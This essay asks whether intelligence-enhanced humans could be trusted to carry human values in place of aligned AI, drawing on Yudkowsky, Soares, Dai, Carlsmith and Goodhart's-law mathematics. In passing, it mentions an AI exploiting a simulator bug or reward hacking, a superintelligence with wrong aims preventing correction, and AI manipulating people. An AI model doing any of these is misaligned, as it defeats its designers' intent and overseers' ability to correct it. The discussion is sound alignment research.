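# Whether Humans Can Be Trusted to Carry Human Values

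## The proposal to entrust enhanced humans, and the objection to it

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues the aims people want it to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, describes it as the problem of creating agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". One failure the agenda mentions is an agent that learns to exploit a bug in its simulated environment instead of learning the intended task. Designers can spot that and retrain the agent. The larger worry is that a system far more capable than any human could have the wrong aims and prevent anyone from correcting it.

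That definition refers to a single user. An AI that carries out one person's intentions perfectly is aligned with that person, but it may still be a disaster for everybody else. Any claim that a mind is aligned therefore has to specify with whom. Applied to a human, "aligned" has to mean something looser than it does for a machine, roughly that the people who have to live with the person's choices would consider them good.

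Nobody can write down what people value, since their wishes conflict and many rest on ignorance. Some researchers therefore suggest that an AI should extrapolate human values. It would estimate what people would want after reflection, meaning if they knew more, had thought their values through and had resolved the conflicts among them. The best-known version is called coherent extrapolated volition. For example, a person today would have no settled view on what share of a distant galaxy should go to wild animals. An extrapolating AI would work out what she would conclude after, say, a thousand years of study and conversation in safe surroundings, and would act on that. Its designers would first have to specify what kind of thinking counts as an improvement, and then get the AI to care about the result.

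Many people who work on AI risk doubt that anyone can do this soon. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that researchers' belief that they have solved alignment is not yet good evidence that they have. They think handing the work to an AI would not solve this problem, because nobody has correct answers to train it on or a way to check whether its proposed solution is safe. Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety and decision theory, also worries that AI systems may become good at producing persuasive moral arguments before they become good at producing correct ones, because training an AI takes large amounts of data or fast, inexpensive feedback, and philosophy provides neither.

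### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

The alternative is to make some people much more intelligent and give them the hard questions. The proposal is attractive because people already have human values. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, so raising a person's intelligence does not require creating decency from nothing.

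Their version of the proposal is modest. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they are fooling themselves, and might then solve the technical problem of aligning an AI, provided they have years or decades and the race to build superintelligence stops in the meantime. *biological superintelligence a solution to ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that superintelligent humans would solve the alignment problem "by avoiding" it, if they arrive before human-level AI. Nobody would align a machine, and the enhanced humans would take the place the machine would have had, so this version requires far more trust in them than the modest one does.

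Most proposed routes to enhancement are biological. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* covers repeated rounds of embryo selection, changes to the genes that parents pass on, gene editing in the brains of living adults, and brain-computer interfaces. Brain emulation is a digital route that would copy a human brain into software, which could run faster than the original. These methods are still largely hypothetical as ways to produce people well beyond today's range, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

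There is also a quick argument that more intelligence would be good in general. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, applies a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk of catastrophe, and it would be odd if today's level happened to be the best one, so raising it probably lowers the risk. The essay acknowledges that this is not proof. Even if the argument works, it is about humanity as a whole getting smarter and gives no reason to let a few enhanced people decide a question for everyone else.

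Yudkowsky used to be more doubtful about enhancing humans. In a passage that came up in the discussion of Dai's older forum post, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he wrote that enhancement raised real safety difficulties and that he would have to ask seriously whether a friendly AI should come first. Dai took the other side. He argued that humans seem barely smart enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if the same level of intelligence were enough to build a safe one. It therefore made sense to him to invest in producing more geniuses before trying. One commenter objected that motivating very smart people to reduce AI risk "is itself an alignment problem", since they might decide to speed AI up or do nothing.

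### What one would have to trust

A carrier of values is a person, group or system whose decisions determine which values shape the future. A parliament is a weak carrier because the next parliament can undo most of its work. An AI that nobody can switch off would be a strong carrier, and so would a small group of people that such an AI obeyed.

A trustworthy carrier must first have values close enough to other people's. How close they must be depends partly on whether value is fragile, meaning that a small error in the values someone pursues can destroy most of the worth of the result. If value is fragile, an ordinary moral disagreement between decent people could do great harm once one side has the power to remake the world.

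The carrier's values also have to last after the carrier gains power. Present good behaviour is weak evidence that they will, because people who need one another's cooperation have reasons to be pleasant that disappear when the need does. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, an entry in a personal wiki on AI safety, records a remark that human friendliness is largely a tool for getting along with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone acquires a lot more of it. Finally, the values have to withstand manipulation and give sensible guidance in situations unlike those in which they formed. Someone can meet one of these demands without meeting the others, as a kind but gullible ruler would.

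The proposal doesn't specify how much of this enhanced people would need, because that depends on the job. Suppose an enhancement programme produces twelve adults much more capable than any living scientist. They come from several countries, and a committee has picked them for ability and good conduct. One could ask at least three things of them.

*Solving a technical problem.* A government asks the panel to work out how to build an AI that reliably accepts correction, and to write down the design and the reasoning behind it. Outside experts examine the work, and elected officials decide whether anyone builds it. Differences in values matter little here, because two of the twelve may disagree about God, animals and taxes and still agree that a proof has a gap. Panel members could still be careless or dishonest, or secretly work for someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a human alignment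 problem "in the weak sense" remains even for this job, meaning that people hired to do something also have interests of their own. They add that this problem matters much more when the task is to create superintelligence.

*Judging what is valuable.* Now the government asks the same twelve people how much a chicken's suffering counts, whether software minds have rights, and whether a vast population of mildly happy people is better than a small and very happy one. It plans to build their answers into a powerful AI's goals. Outside experts can check these answers only against their own values and their own sense of what a good argument is, and they disagree about both.

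There is a serious case for giving this job to very intelligent people. *HIA and X-risk part 1* treats judgement and wisdom as difficult cognitive tasks and points out that even values depend on understanding, so more brainpower ought to help. Dai thinks the vast majority of people lack both the raw cognitive capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition for reflecting on their values in a positive way. Enhancement could supply the capacity, but it is much less clear how it would supply the tradition, which people learn from one another and which might be a bad one.

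Staffing the panel also becomes harder. If one of the twelve is poor at mathematics, the government can bring in a better mathematician without changing the goal. But if it dismisses a member because her moral verdicts look wrong, it is using its own values to change whose values count.

*Holding lasting power.* In the last version, the twelve direct the AI systems, or a state that has them, and nobody can remove the twelve or reverse their decisions. A commenter on *why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans* distinguishes the intelligence that helps with research from the kind that "takes over the world", and guesses that human brains alone could never reach the second kind. That may well be right, but the panel could still hold enormous power by controlling machines, as people of quite ordinary ability have done by controlling an army or a state.

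A purely technical post can also come to carry a great deal of power. If nobody outside the panel can follow the AI's design, the outside experts end up approving whatever the twelve recommend. *HIA and X-risk part 1* warns of a similar risk. When only a small portion of people can use a technology that empowers its users, a morally deviating minority may capture it, or the people with access may start to deviate. The essay proposes making enhancement widely available, so that the majority also gains strength and can keep restraining the few. A panel of twelve would instead concentrate power in a few people, so this part of the case for enhancement does not apply to it.

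### Where the objection comes from

Dai's term "human safety problem" means a failure known from AI safety that also occurs in humans. Issawiki gives the example of distributional shift, in which a mind meets situations unlike those that formed its judgments. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office. Likewise, a person may face a situation that nothing in her experience has prepared her for, and the modern world is unlike the one in which humans evolved. The wiki also compares reward hacking, where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, to drug addiction in people, though its editor marks the comparison as speculative.

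In posts of December 2018, Dai asked AI researchers not to assume that humans are safe. Much work at the time aimed to show that an AI would stay safe if a team of humans trained and supervised it, which proves little if the humans themselves are unsafe. In the discussion that followed, he explained how much comparing humans with machines had changed his view. He had previously thought of humans as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspected that they behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly everywhere around it. He floated one remedy that is the opposite of enhancement, which was to shift power away from humans, who are probably unsafe, and towards new AIs that designers make safe from the ground up.

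In November 2025 Dai published a list of the problems he had spent years trying to get others to see. One group concerns the interaction between human nature and AI. It includes conflicts between people's values, and the suspicion that much of morality comes from status games that amplify random parts of what humans care about. It also includes values that people can satisfy only at one another's expense, such as the wish for high status. He listed two more problems under distributional shift. Power may corrupt people or reveal what they were like all along, and AI may manipulate humans, whether or not anyone intends it.

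This list concerns ordinary humans in a world with powerful AI. It does not mention enhanced humans, and Dai does not seem to regard it as a reason against enhancement. When another forum user recently described Dai's preferred plan as a pause in AI development together with human intelligence enhancement, Dai answered the user's question without disputing the description. Anyone who uses the list against the proposal therefore has to add the premise that enhancement does not correct these faults.

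### The argument in four premises

With that premise added, the objection runs as follows.

1. Human values differ in ways that matter at the scale of power involved.
2. Great power worsens human values, or shows them to be worse than they seemed.
3. Manipulation can shift human values, and those values give poor guidance in new situations.
4. Enhancement does not repair these faults, and it enlarges their effects.

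Therefore the alignment problem remains, now for humans.

Premises 1 to 3 are independent of one another. Twelve people who agreed with the rest of humanity about everything could still become tyrants, and even an incorruptible panel could hold values that most of humanity finds repugnant. So a defender of the proposal must refute more than the claim about disagreement. Premise 4 is different because the first three describe people as they are now. If enhancement cured the faults, the first three could all be true of us and false of the panel.

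The conclusion is ambiguous, and I suspect a good deal of disagreement comes from this.

Much of the disagreement may come from an ambiguity in the conclusion. It could mean that some problem of trust remains, which is close to certain, or that a problem as hard as aligning an AI remains. The second claim does not follow from the four premises, because none of them compares humans with machines.

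How strongly the premises apply also depends on the job the enhanced humans are given. Premise 1 has little force against the technical job, and the others matter mainly to the extent that outsiders cannot check the work. Premises 1 and 3 apply directly to a panel that judges what is valuable, even if it has no power. All four apply in full to a panel that holds lasting power.

The best-known reply disputes premise 1. Its supporters hold that all humans share the same complex mental machinery because of how evolution works, so human disagreements are smaller than they look. The claim about shared machinery is known as psychological unity. Surveys that measure the similarity of people's values are also relevant to premise 1. Neither counts against premise 2, and psychological unity may even strengthen it, because if everyone has the same machinery, everyone has whatever part of it responds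 badly to power.

Defenders answer premise 2 by saying that we can choose the right people. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that humans have a chance of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic. This reply fits poorly with the appeal to a shared nature, since selection is only useful if people differ in ways that matter. Defenders usually answer premise 3 by saying that careful reasoning can catch the mistakes of gut feeling, and that people can check one another. They answer premise 4 with the claim that more intelligent people would see their own biases more clearly and correct for them.

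Other replies do not dispute the premises. One can give enhanced people only the technical job, raise their intelligence slowly, and keep everyone else strong enough to refuse them, so that enhanced people have less power to act on their faults. One can also accept that the faults are real but reject the stronger reading of the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, call fears of a power grab entirely reasonable but still expect the problem to be more tractable than controlling a superintelligence whose mind nobody understands.

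## Whether humans are aligned with one another

Premise 1 holds that human values differ in ways that matter at the scale of power involved. People disagree, but most live together in reasonable peace. The premise therefore needs a reason to think that disagreements that do little harm today would do great harm once one party could remake the world. In his essay *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith constructs such a reason by asking what follows if claims that Yudkowsky and others make about AI also apply to people.

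### Carlsmith's argument

The argument starts from value fragility, Yudkowsky's claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless detailed human values shape it, and that losing a single component of those values can be enough to ruin it. If whoever shapes the future had every human value except a dislike of boredom, they might replay one highly optimised experience for ever. If they lacked only the wish for contact with reality, they might put everyone into experience machines, which give people a pleasant life that isn't really happening. If they didn't care about consciousness, they might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything. At times Yudkowsky seems to extend the point to any small change. He expects that if an AI worked from an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what it made would fall rapidly as the bytes mutated.

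A later essay, Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), defines value fragility more neutrally, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. "Importantly different" is weaker than "worthless", and it matters a good deal which of the two someone means.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument that a small difference in values would matter so much. It is a variant of Goodhart's law that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two ways of scoring options may agree well over the options that people normally meet, but that agreement may break down over the far larger space that an extreme optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure would then be no better, by the right measure, than an option drawn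 at random. If the options are all the possible arrangements of matter, a random one is worthless to almost everybody. Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain much better when and why the agreement breaks down.

This reasoning applies to any two sets of values that differ, however slightly, including those of two humans. Carlsmith therefore asks how many humans would also count as misaligned. People have similar bodies, genes, cognitive architecture and ways of growing up, which an AI would not share, but he points out that nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough to exempt humans from the argument.

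People might still disagree about values however long they thought. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained why they don't expect long reflection to bring an AI into agreement with humans, and Carlsmith thinks much of their explanation applies to humans too. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of improvised parts, whose eventual behaviour depends on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts, and human minds look similar. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, while nothing comparable corrects a choice of values. If there are no moral facts for reflection to discover (moral anti-realism), a person who reflects has only her starting point and the demand for consistency to guide her, and other people have different starting points.

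Together, these claims suggest that most humans are "paperclippers" relative to one another. The word refers to a stock example in AI safety, an AI that turns the universe into paperclips because it values nothing else. By the same standard, a person should not trust who she will be tomorrow, because reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion may change her values very slightly.

Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view either. He presents it as where a set of commitments leads: smart agents seek power, somebody will optimise the future extremely hard, value is fragile, and nothing outside us anchors moral reflection. He considers all of these open to question, and guesses that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips" if they had such power. The essay is best read as a call for consistency. Anyone who uses fragility to argue that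 an AI must have almost exactly the right values, but would trust an enhanced human with the same power, has to explain why the human case is different.

### Two people and a million futures

A small calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose Ana will choose one of a million possible futures, and Ben will have to live in it. Each of them gives every future a score, with an average of 0, and a typical future lies about one standard deviation from that average. Their scores correlate at 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The 0.9 is an assumption; how similar people's values are when researchers measure them is a separate question.

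Suppose first that all the scores follow normal distributions, or bell curves. The best of a million draws is then on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so Ana's favourite future scores about 4.9 for her. Ben's expected score for that future is hers multiplied by the correlation, 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4. He would have got about 4.9 by choosing for himself, so he loses about half a standard deviation. Only about six of the million futures would have suited him better than one that scores 4.4. Searching more futures does not hurt him, since if Ana picks the best of a trillion, she gets about 7.1 and he gets about 6.4.

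Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove the general version. They study a goal, a measure that somebody optimises in its place, and the discrepancy between the two. Call the variance of the goal *a*, the variance of the discrepancy *b*, and the covariance between goal and discrepancy *c*. If everything is normal and *a* is larger than *b*, then selecting only options whose measure exceeds a high threshold *m* gives an expected goal of about

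(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*.

Here Ben's score is the goal and Ana's is the measure, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is −0.1. The fraction is 0.9, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that within the selected group the correlation between goal and measure falls towards zero as the threshold rises. They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps growing anyway. Ben could learn very little from Ana's ranking of her ten favourite futures about which he would like best, but he would probably like all ten a great deal.

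So people's values can diverge at the extremes without much harm to anyone, provided their disagreement is normally distributed. This changes if the disagreement has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are many thousands of times as rich as the average.

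Suppose that Ana's score for a future is Ben's score plus a separate disagreement term. Ben's scores are normal as before. The disagreement follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that the overall correlation is still 0.9. Among a thousand futures, the largest disagreement is typically about as big as Ben's highest score, a little over three of his standard deviations. Among a million, the largest disagreement is typically about 33 of his standard deviations, while his highest score is just under five. Ana's favourite is then almost certainly a future she rates highly for reasons that don't matter to Ben. His expected score for it is about 0.1, barely higher than for a future picked at random.

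This is because a very high total can arise in two ways. If Ben's score and the disagreement both have thin tails, the total is most likely very high because both are high. If the disagreement has a heavy tail, a very high total most likely comes from one enormous disagreement and an unremarkable score for Ben. We can't tell from the correlation of 0.9 which case applies, because it mostly describes ordinary options and the winner is extreme. So two people can agree that humans are broadly similar and still disagree completely about whether it would be safe to give one person the galaxies.

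*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training language models on imperfect reward scores, proves two results about selecting for a high score. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to its average as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent and has a thin enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

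Moderate selection can be better than strict selection when the goal is bounded and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that as selection gets stricter, the goal at first improves, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection at all. They derive a rule of thumb for such cases. At a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the heavy tail, so they don't show that human disagreement is hopeless in general. For normally distributed discrepancies, they find only a very weak effect. If the goal itself has the heavier tail, the measure becomes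 an excellent guide at the extremes. For Ben, this would mean that he considers some futures enormously good and that Ana is just as enthusiastic about them.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025), these cases form a series in which optimising the measure goes from useful to useless to harmful as the discrepancy between measure and goal becomes heavier-tailed relative to the goal.

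The favourable results depend on a condition that human values may not meet. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of the true value. When it isn't, they show by example that optimisation can achieve nothing even if the errors are normally distributed. In human terms, Ana and Ben might agree exactly about excellent and terrible futures but disagree strongly about middling ones. Ana would then give her highest scores to middling futures that she overrates, and Ben would get something middling.

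Dependence can also make matters much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest discrepancies occur where the goal is lowest, and optimisation drives the goal down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the goal sinks to its minimum. People's disagreements can take this form. A vengeful ruler, for instance, may most prefer the futures in which his enemies suffer most. The wish for high status has a milder version of the same structure, and Dai counts it among the values that people can satisfy only at one another's expense.

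How bad an average outcome would be depends on which outcomes are being considered. Yudkowsky's bleak conclusion depends on considering all possible arrangements of matter, nearly all of which are lifeless. But human agreement may partly work by ruling some outcomes out. Almost anyone in Ana's position would reject every future in which all humans die before comparing the rest. If she then optimised for something Ben doesn't care about, he could expect an average outcome from the remaining futures, which might be strange and disappointing but would have people in it. This may partly explain Carlsmith's guess that many humans would do far better than paperclips.

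*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a stand-in for the true objective will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in carries an astronomical number of bits of information. This does not settle the human case, though it appears to support the pessimists. Humans already have values, so nobody has to write them down bit by bit, and whether two people share enough of the relevant information is the point in dispute. Under the paper's more encouraging theorem, Goldilocks' Law, some stand-in will leave things better than they are now, however few bits one can supply, provided the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

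### Cases where people seem to come apart

None of these papers measures the tails of human moral disagreement. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score text for how well people would like it, and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. That is mildly reassuring about chatbots, but it is very little evidence of what two people would want done with a galaxy. To learn that, one has to look at what people say they value.

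Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that moral views agree on familiar cases because people developed all of them to fit those cases. Under almost every view, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He compares the views to train lines that share a stretch of track through the middle of a city and end in towns on opposite sides of the map. He suggests that utilitarianism, taken to the extreme, would mean tiling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He is exaggerating, and few utilitarians or believers would accept either outcome. But his examples show what a heavy-tailed disagreement would look like, since the religious ideal has almost no value for the utilitarian.

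Classical and negative utilitarians are a clearer example. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering on one scale and want the largest total, while strict negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Today they might work in the same office and give to the same charities, because both think relieving severe pain is good. Carlsmith observes that with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians for nothingness.

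The damage would be unequal. A strict negative utilitarian could accept a galaxy full of bliss if it contained no suffering, because she has no objection to happiness, but a classical utilitarian would see an empty galaxy as the loss of nearly everything. He would also accept some suffering in exchange for enough extra bliss, so his ideal galaxy might still horrify her. Alignment between two people therefore need not be symmetrical, since one may be much safer under the other's control than the other way around.

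Yudkowsky lists the experience machine among the ways a future could lose its value, but Carlsmith has friends who would accept such a future, and some who would accept endless repetition of the best possible experience. If they still felt that way after full reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith isn't fond of experience machines either, but he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative was paperclips. On that view, the friends' future has lost something important but also kept something important. This fits Carlsmith's own definition of fragility, but not the claim that a single missing component leaves nothing of worth.

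Even people who share a theory might disagree about its details. Classical utilitarians could end up with slightly different conceptions of the best kind of pleasure, and each group might then regard a galaxy devoted to the other's preferred pleasure as wasted. It is hard to say whether they would care that much. A group whose conception lost out might well decide that 95 per cent of the maximum value is good enough.

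Most human conflict comes from partial values, which favour oneself, one's family or one's own group, rather than from different theories of pleasure. In Carlsmith's example of full egoists, Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. They may have identical tastes in food, music and holidays and still be badly misaligned. When they divide a fixed stock of goods, they rank the possible divisions in opposite order, but if their shares are fixed, both prefer a larger stock to a smaller one. Egoists can therefore get on tolerably well while each needs the other to produce things, but they run into trouble if Bob no longer needs Sally for anything.

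However, partial values may have a ceiling. Bob can only eat, own or enjoy so much, and he could satisfy every personal wish with a tiny fraction of his galaxy. If he cared even slightly about other people, the rest might go to them. Carlsmith mentions this reply, which he calls saturation, and regards it as another convenient empirical hypothesis. He asks why, if saturation solves the problem, designers couldn't make an AI's values saturate as well.

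That is a fair question to put to anyone who thinks AI alignment is nearly impossible, but it does not show that the reply is wrong about Bob. Saturation also affects the tails, because a person whose wishes can be fully satisfied cannot enormously prefer one future to another. The extreme scores come from values with no upper limit, such as a wish for as many happy minds as possible, or for the greatest possible glory of a god or a nation. The most impartial and principled candidates for the panel of twelve, who want to do as much good as they can, may therefore be a greater risk to people who disagree with them than a moderately selfish candidate who would be content with a large house.

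All of these cases involve people who differ in some definite and important respect, and one can object that such examples are misleading. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, makes this objection to Yudkowsky's original examples. Carlsmith quotes her remark that one could "prove" human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet software that has learned to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. Its errors are small and spread across the whole face. If minds that learn human values make errors of this kind, examples with a whole value missing are a poor guide to the errors to expect. People learn their values from other people, so the point applies to them at least as well.

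The comparison with face generators helps, but it has two limits. First, a face generator produces typical faces, while extremal Goodhart concerns the single option that scores highest, and a system can be good at producing typical examples but poor at handling that extreme. Second, some people lack a value that others consider essential. The friends who would enter an experience machine understand what it is and don't mind losing contact with reality.

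### Whether people would converge on reflection

A defender of the proposal can accept all of this about people as they are now and reply that it is weak evidence about what they would value after proper reflection. The negative utilitarian may be making a mistake that she would find with another century of study. If most people would come to hold similar enough values after reflection, their present disagreements are no more alarming than those of students who will agree once they have checked their work.

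Carlsmith calls this hypothesis strong, convenient and so far undefended. It is convenient because it gives believers in value fragility a reason to fear AIs without also fearing other people. He makes the same complaint about a more specific version, which says that people who reflect would try to avoid conclusions that depend on accidents of their starting point. This version is also a guess about where human reflection leads.

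His charge is that a defence is lacking, and the kind of defence available depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, and careful thinkers can discover them, convergence has an obvious cause, as it does in mathematics. A moral realist who holds this view can reject the step in the argument that leaves reflection without an anchor, but she would then have to consider whether a very intelligent AI could discover the same facts. If there are no moral facts, convergence would have to come from something that people share and AIs lack. The usual candidate is shared mental machinery, which needs a separate argument.

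*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay Stafiniak (2026) wrote with the AI model Claude, argues that the claim that value is fragile fails whether or not human values converge on reflection. If they do converge, people as different as Aztec priests who sacrificed children and modern Scandinavian social democrats would end up with similar values. The set of starting points that lead to those values must then be enormous, so value is not fragile. If they don't converge, there is no single thing called "human values" for an AI to miss, and the complaint becomes only "it might not end up with my values", which describes an ordinary political conflict.

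The first half is only as sound as its assumption. Stafiniak offers some evidence for convergence, mainly that many cultures have moved towards wider moral concern and less tolerance of cruelty, though he admits that the movement has been uneven. It is also hard to distinguish from the effects of trade, conquest and imitation, which could make cultures more alike without much reflection. And even if many human starting points lead to the same values, we would not know whether an AI's starting point is among them, although this matters less for the question of trusting humans.

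The second half gives the objector almost everything premise 1 requires. The premise requires only that the people who carry values into the future might carry ones that others have good reason to dread, not that there be a single correct set of human values. "Political conflict" is a fair name for that when one side has an army or a superintelligence and the other has neither. Stafiniak himself worries about a powerful AI system locking in values that are stable and coherent but look monstrous from outside, and twelve people whom nobody can remove could do the same.

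Convergence would also have to happen before the panel acts. Even if its members would agree with everyone else after a thousand years of study, that helps little if they act in the first week. Carlsmith asks who will be disposed to reflect in the relevant way, and someone who takes power with firm convictions may see no need to reflect for that long. A panel that only gives advice has less chance to do damage in the meantime, because others can wait, argue and ask again.

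### The comparison with population growth

In a comment on *An even deeper atheism*, Matthew Barnett argues that this kind of reasoning leads to implausible conclusions. He accepts that a person will probably fare badly if every powerful agent is wholly indifferent to her, but he rejects the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent with different values makes her worse off. On that claim, if human values don't overlap, every newborn child is such an agent, and population growth should be bad for everyone already alive because it reduces their share of power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though his relative power would be ten times as great. He applies the same reasoning to a world with many human-level AIs, provided they aren't especially warlike, become part of human culture and don't form a natural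 coalition against people.

The comparison is good evidence about everyday life. Newcomers have different values and mostly want things for themselves, but existing people still gain from them because newcomers work, invent and trade. Partial values alone therefore don't make one person dangerous to another. However, population growth seems to prove nothing about extremes, since no newborn gets to choose among a million futures for everybody. In Barnett's example, each newcomer gains a tiny share of power and has to deal with billions of others who hold the rest, whereas in Carlsmith's case one agent takes all the power and optimises as hard as possible. Carlsmith concludes that the problem may be less about values than about the balance of power, a suggestion that belongs with the proposals for limiting what enhanced people may do.

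In the technical job, differences among the twelve would matter mainly if their design quietly built in their own preferences. A panel that judges what is valuable might resemble Barnett's newcomers or Carlsmith's dictator, depending on how its verdicts are used. If they enter a public debate alongside many others, a member with odd views about pleasure is one more voice. If the government builds them into an AI that optimises without limit, her views could decide what happens to galaxies, even though she never held power herself. If the panel itself holds lasting power, the outcome depends on how hard the twelve optimise, whether their values have a ceiling, and the pattern of their disagreements with everyone else. Nobody has measured that pattern, and a correlation of 0.9 between their values and other people's would not reveal it.

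## Whether power corrupts human values

Premise 2, that great power worsens human values or shows them to be worse than they seemed, is a version of an old idea. Most people know it from the historian Lord Acton, who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Econlib's *The Acton Creighton Correspondence* quotes more of the letter, dated 5 April 1887, in which he wrote this. Acton was arguing with another historian, Creighton, about whether to presume that popes and kings did no wrong. He replied that any presumption should go against people who hold power, and should grow with their power. This advice doesn't explain why powerful people behave badly, which matters for the panel because different reasons call for different precautions.

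### Four explanations of bad conduct in power

Imagine that the panel holds lasting power, and that after five years journalists discover that its members have used the state's AI systems to enrich their families and spy on critics.

One explanation is that power changed what the members wanted. They were decent people when they started, but years of deference convinced them that they deserved more than others. If so, choosing better people would not have prevented the abuse, since they would have changed too. The government needed short terms of office, or some way to dismiss a member at the first signs of change.

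Or perhaps the members always cared more about their families than about the public, and only lacked the means to act on it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of research on power, describes evidence that power can profoundly change the people who hold it, and also that it leaves them free to express themselves. Dai also keeps both possibilities open in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, where his example is the power that AI might give people over space colonies or vast virtual environments. If power only reveals what people already wanted, short terms help less, because a new member can start acting on her real wishes in the first week. In that case, the government should have found out more about what the candidates wanted.

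The members may also have been unusual from the start, because the seats attracted applicants who were keen to rule. If so, the government could have chosen members by lot or approached people who would rather have done something else.

Finally, the position itself may have rewarded bad conduct. If members could keep their seats only with the support of the security service, and its chiefs expected favours in return, even a highly principled member would have had to hand out favours or lose her seat to someone who did. Replacing the members would not help until the government changed the terms of the job.

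These explanations can all be true at once. Econlib (2015) quotes a passage that combines the last two: the people in charge would have to do certain things whether they wanted to or not, and someone who disliked power would be about as likely to hold it as a tender-hearted person to become a whipping-master on a slave plantation. A reader commenting below the passage suggests that part of the pattern may be an illusion, since hardly anybody notices when a powerless person is corrupt.

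### The evolutionary account

In two October 2008 posts, Yudkowsky explained why even sincere people might abuse power. Among our ancestors, a chief who used his position to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But he could hardly have become chief by promising to do this, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favored people who honestly believe that the present chief is corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's good, but who enjoy power and exploit it once they have it.

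The young revolutionary in this story means what he says about helping the tribe, and he has no secret plan, not even an unconscious one. After he wins, he thinks he deserves some reward for his work and his children deserve more than other people's, and he still believes he is ruling well.

On this explanation, the revolutionary's conscious wishes do change, but the disposition to change in this way was present all along, so neither "power changes people" nor "power reveals them" fully describes him. He could not have told anyone about the disposition because he didn't know he had it. If the twelve are like him, a government could interview them, get honest answers to every question, and still not learn how they will rule.

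In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky describes humans as running on "corrupted hardware". A person's feeling that it would be best for everyone if she took power is weak evidence that it would be, because human brains tend to produce this feeling whether or not it is true. He therefore recommends a rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when the tribe really would benefit. He deliberately doesn't limit the rule to cases where seizing power merely *seems* beneficial, because every would-be ruler would reply that in his case the benefit is real.

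Yudkowsky still justifies this rule by its consequences. He thinks people with untrustworthy brains cause awful results when they reason that the end justifies the means, so they do better not to reason that way. He does not extend the rule to AIs, which he says need not share the human fault. The rule would apply to the panel in an emergency. If all twelve members concluded that they had to stay in office beyond their term to prevent a disaster, their sincerity should not reassure the public or the members themselves.

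Yudkowsky's evidence for the account is thin. He relies mainly on its fit with the familiar course of revolutions and on one experience of his own. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote his own version of the encounter. When it occurred to him that he could make the reporter look as bad as he liked without anyone objecting, he felt a rush of pleasure. The feeling passed after a few minutes, and he never published the piece. He concluded that people can resist the temptation, citing George Washington as an example, but warned that someone who has resisted once should not take this as proof that she would make a good dictator.

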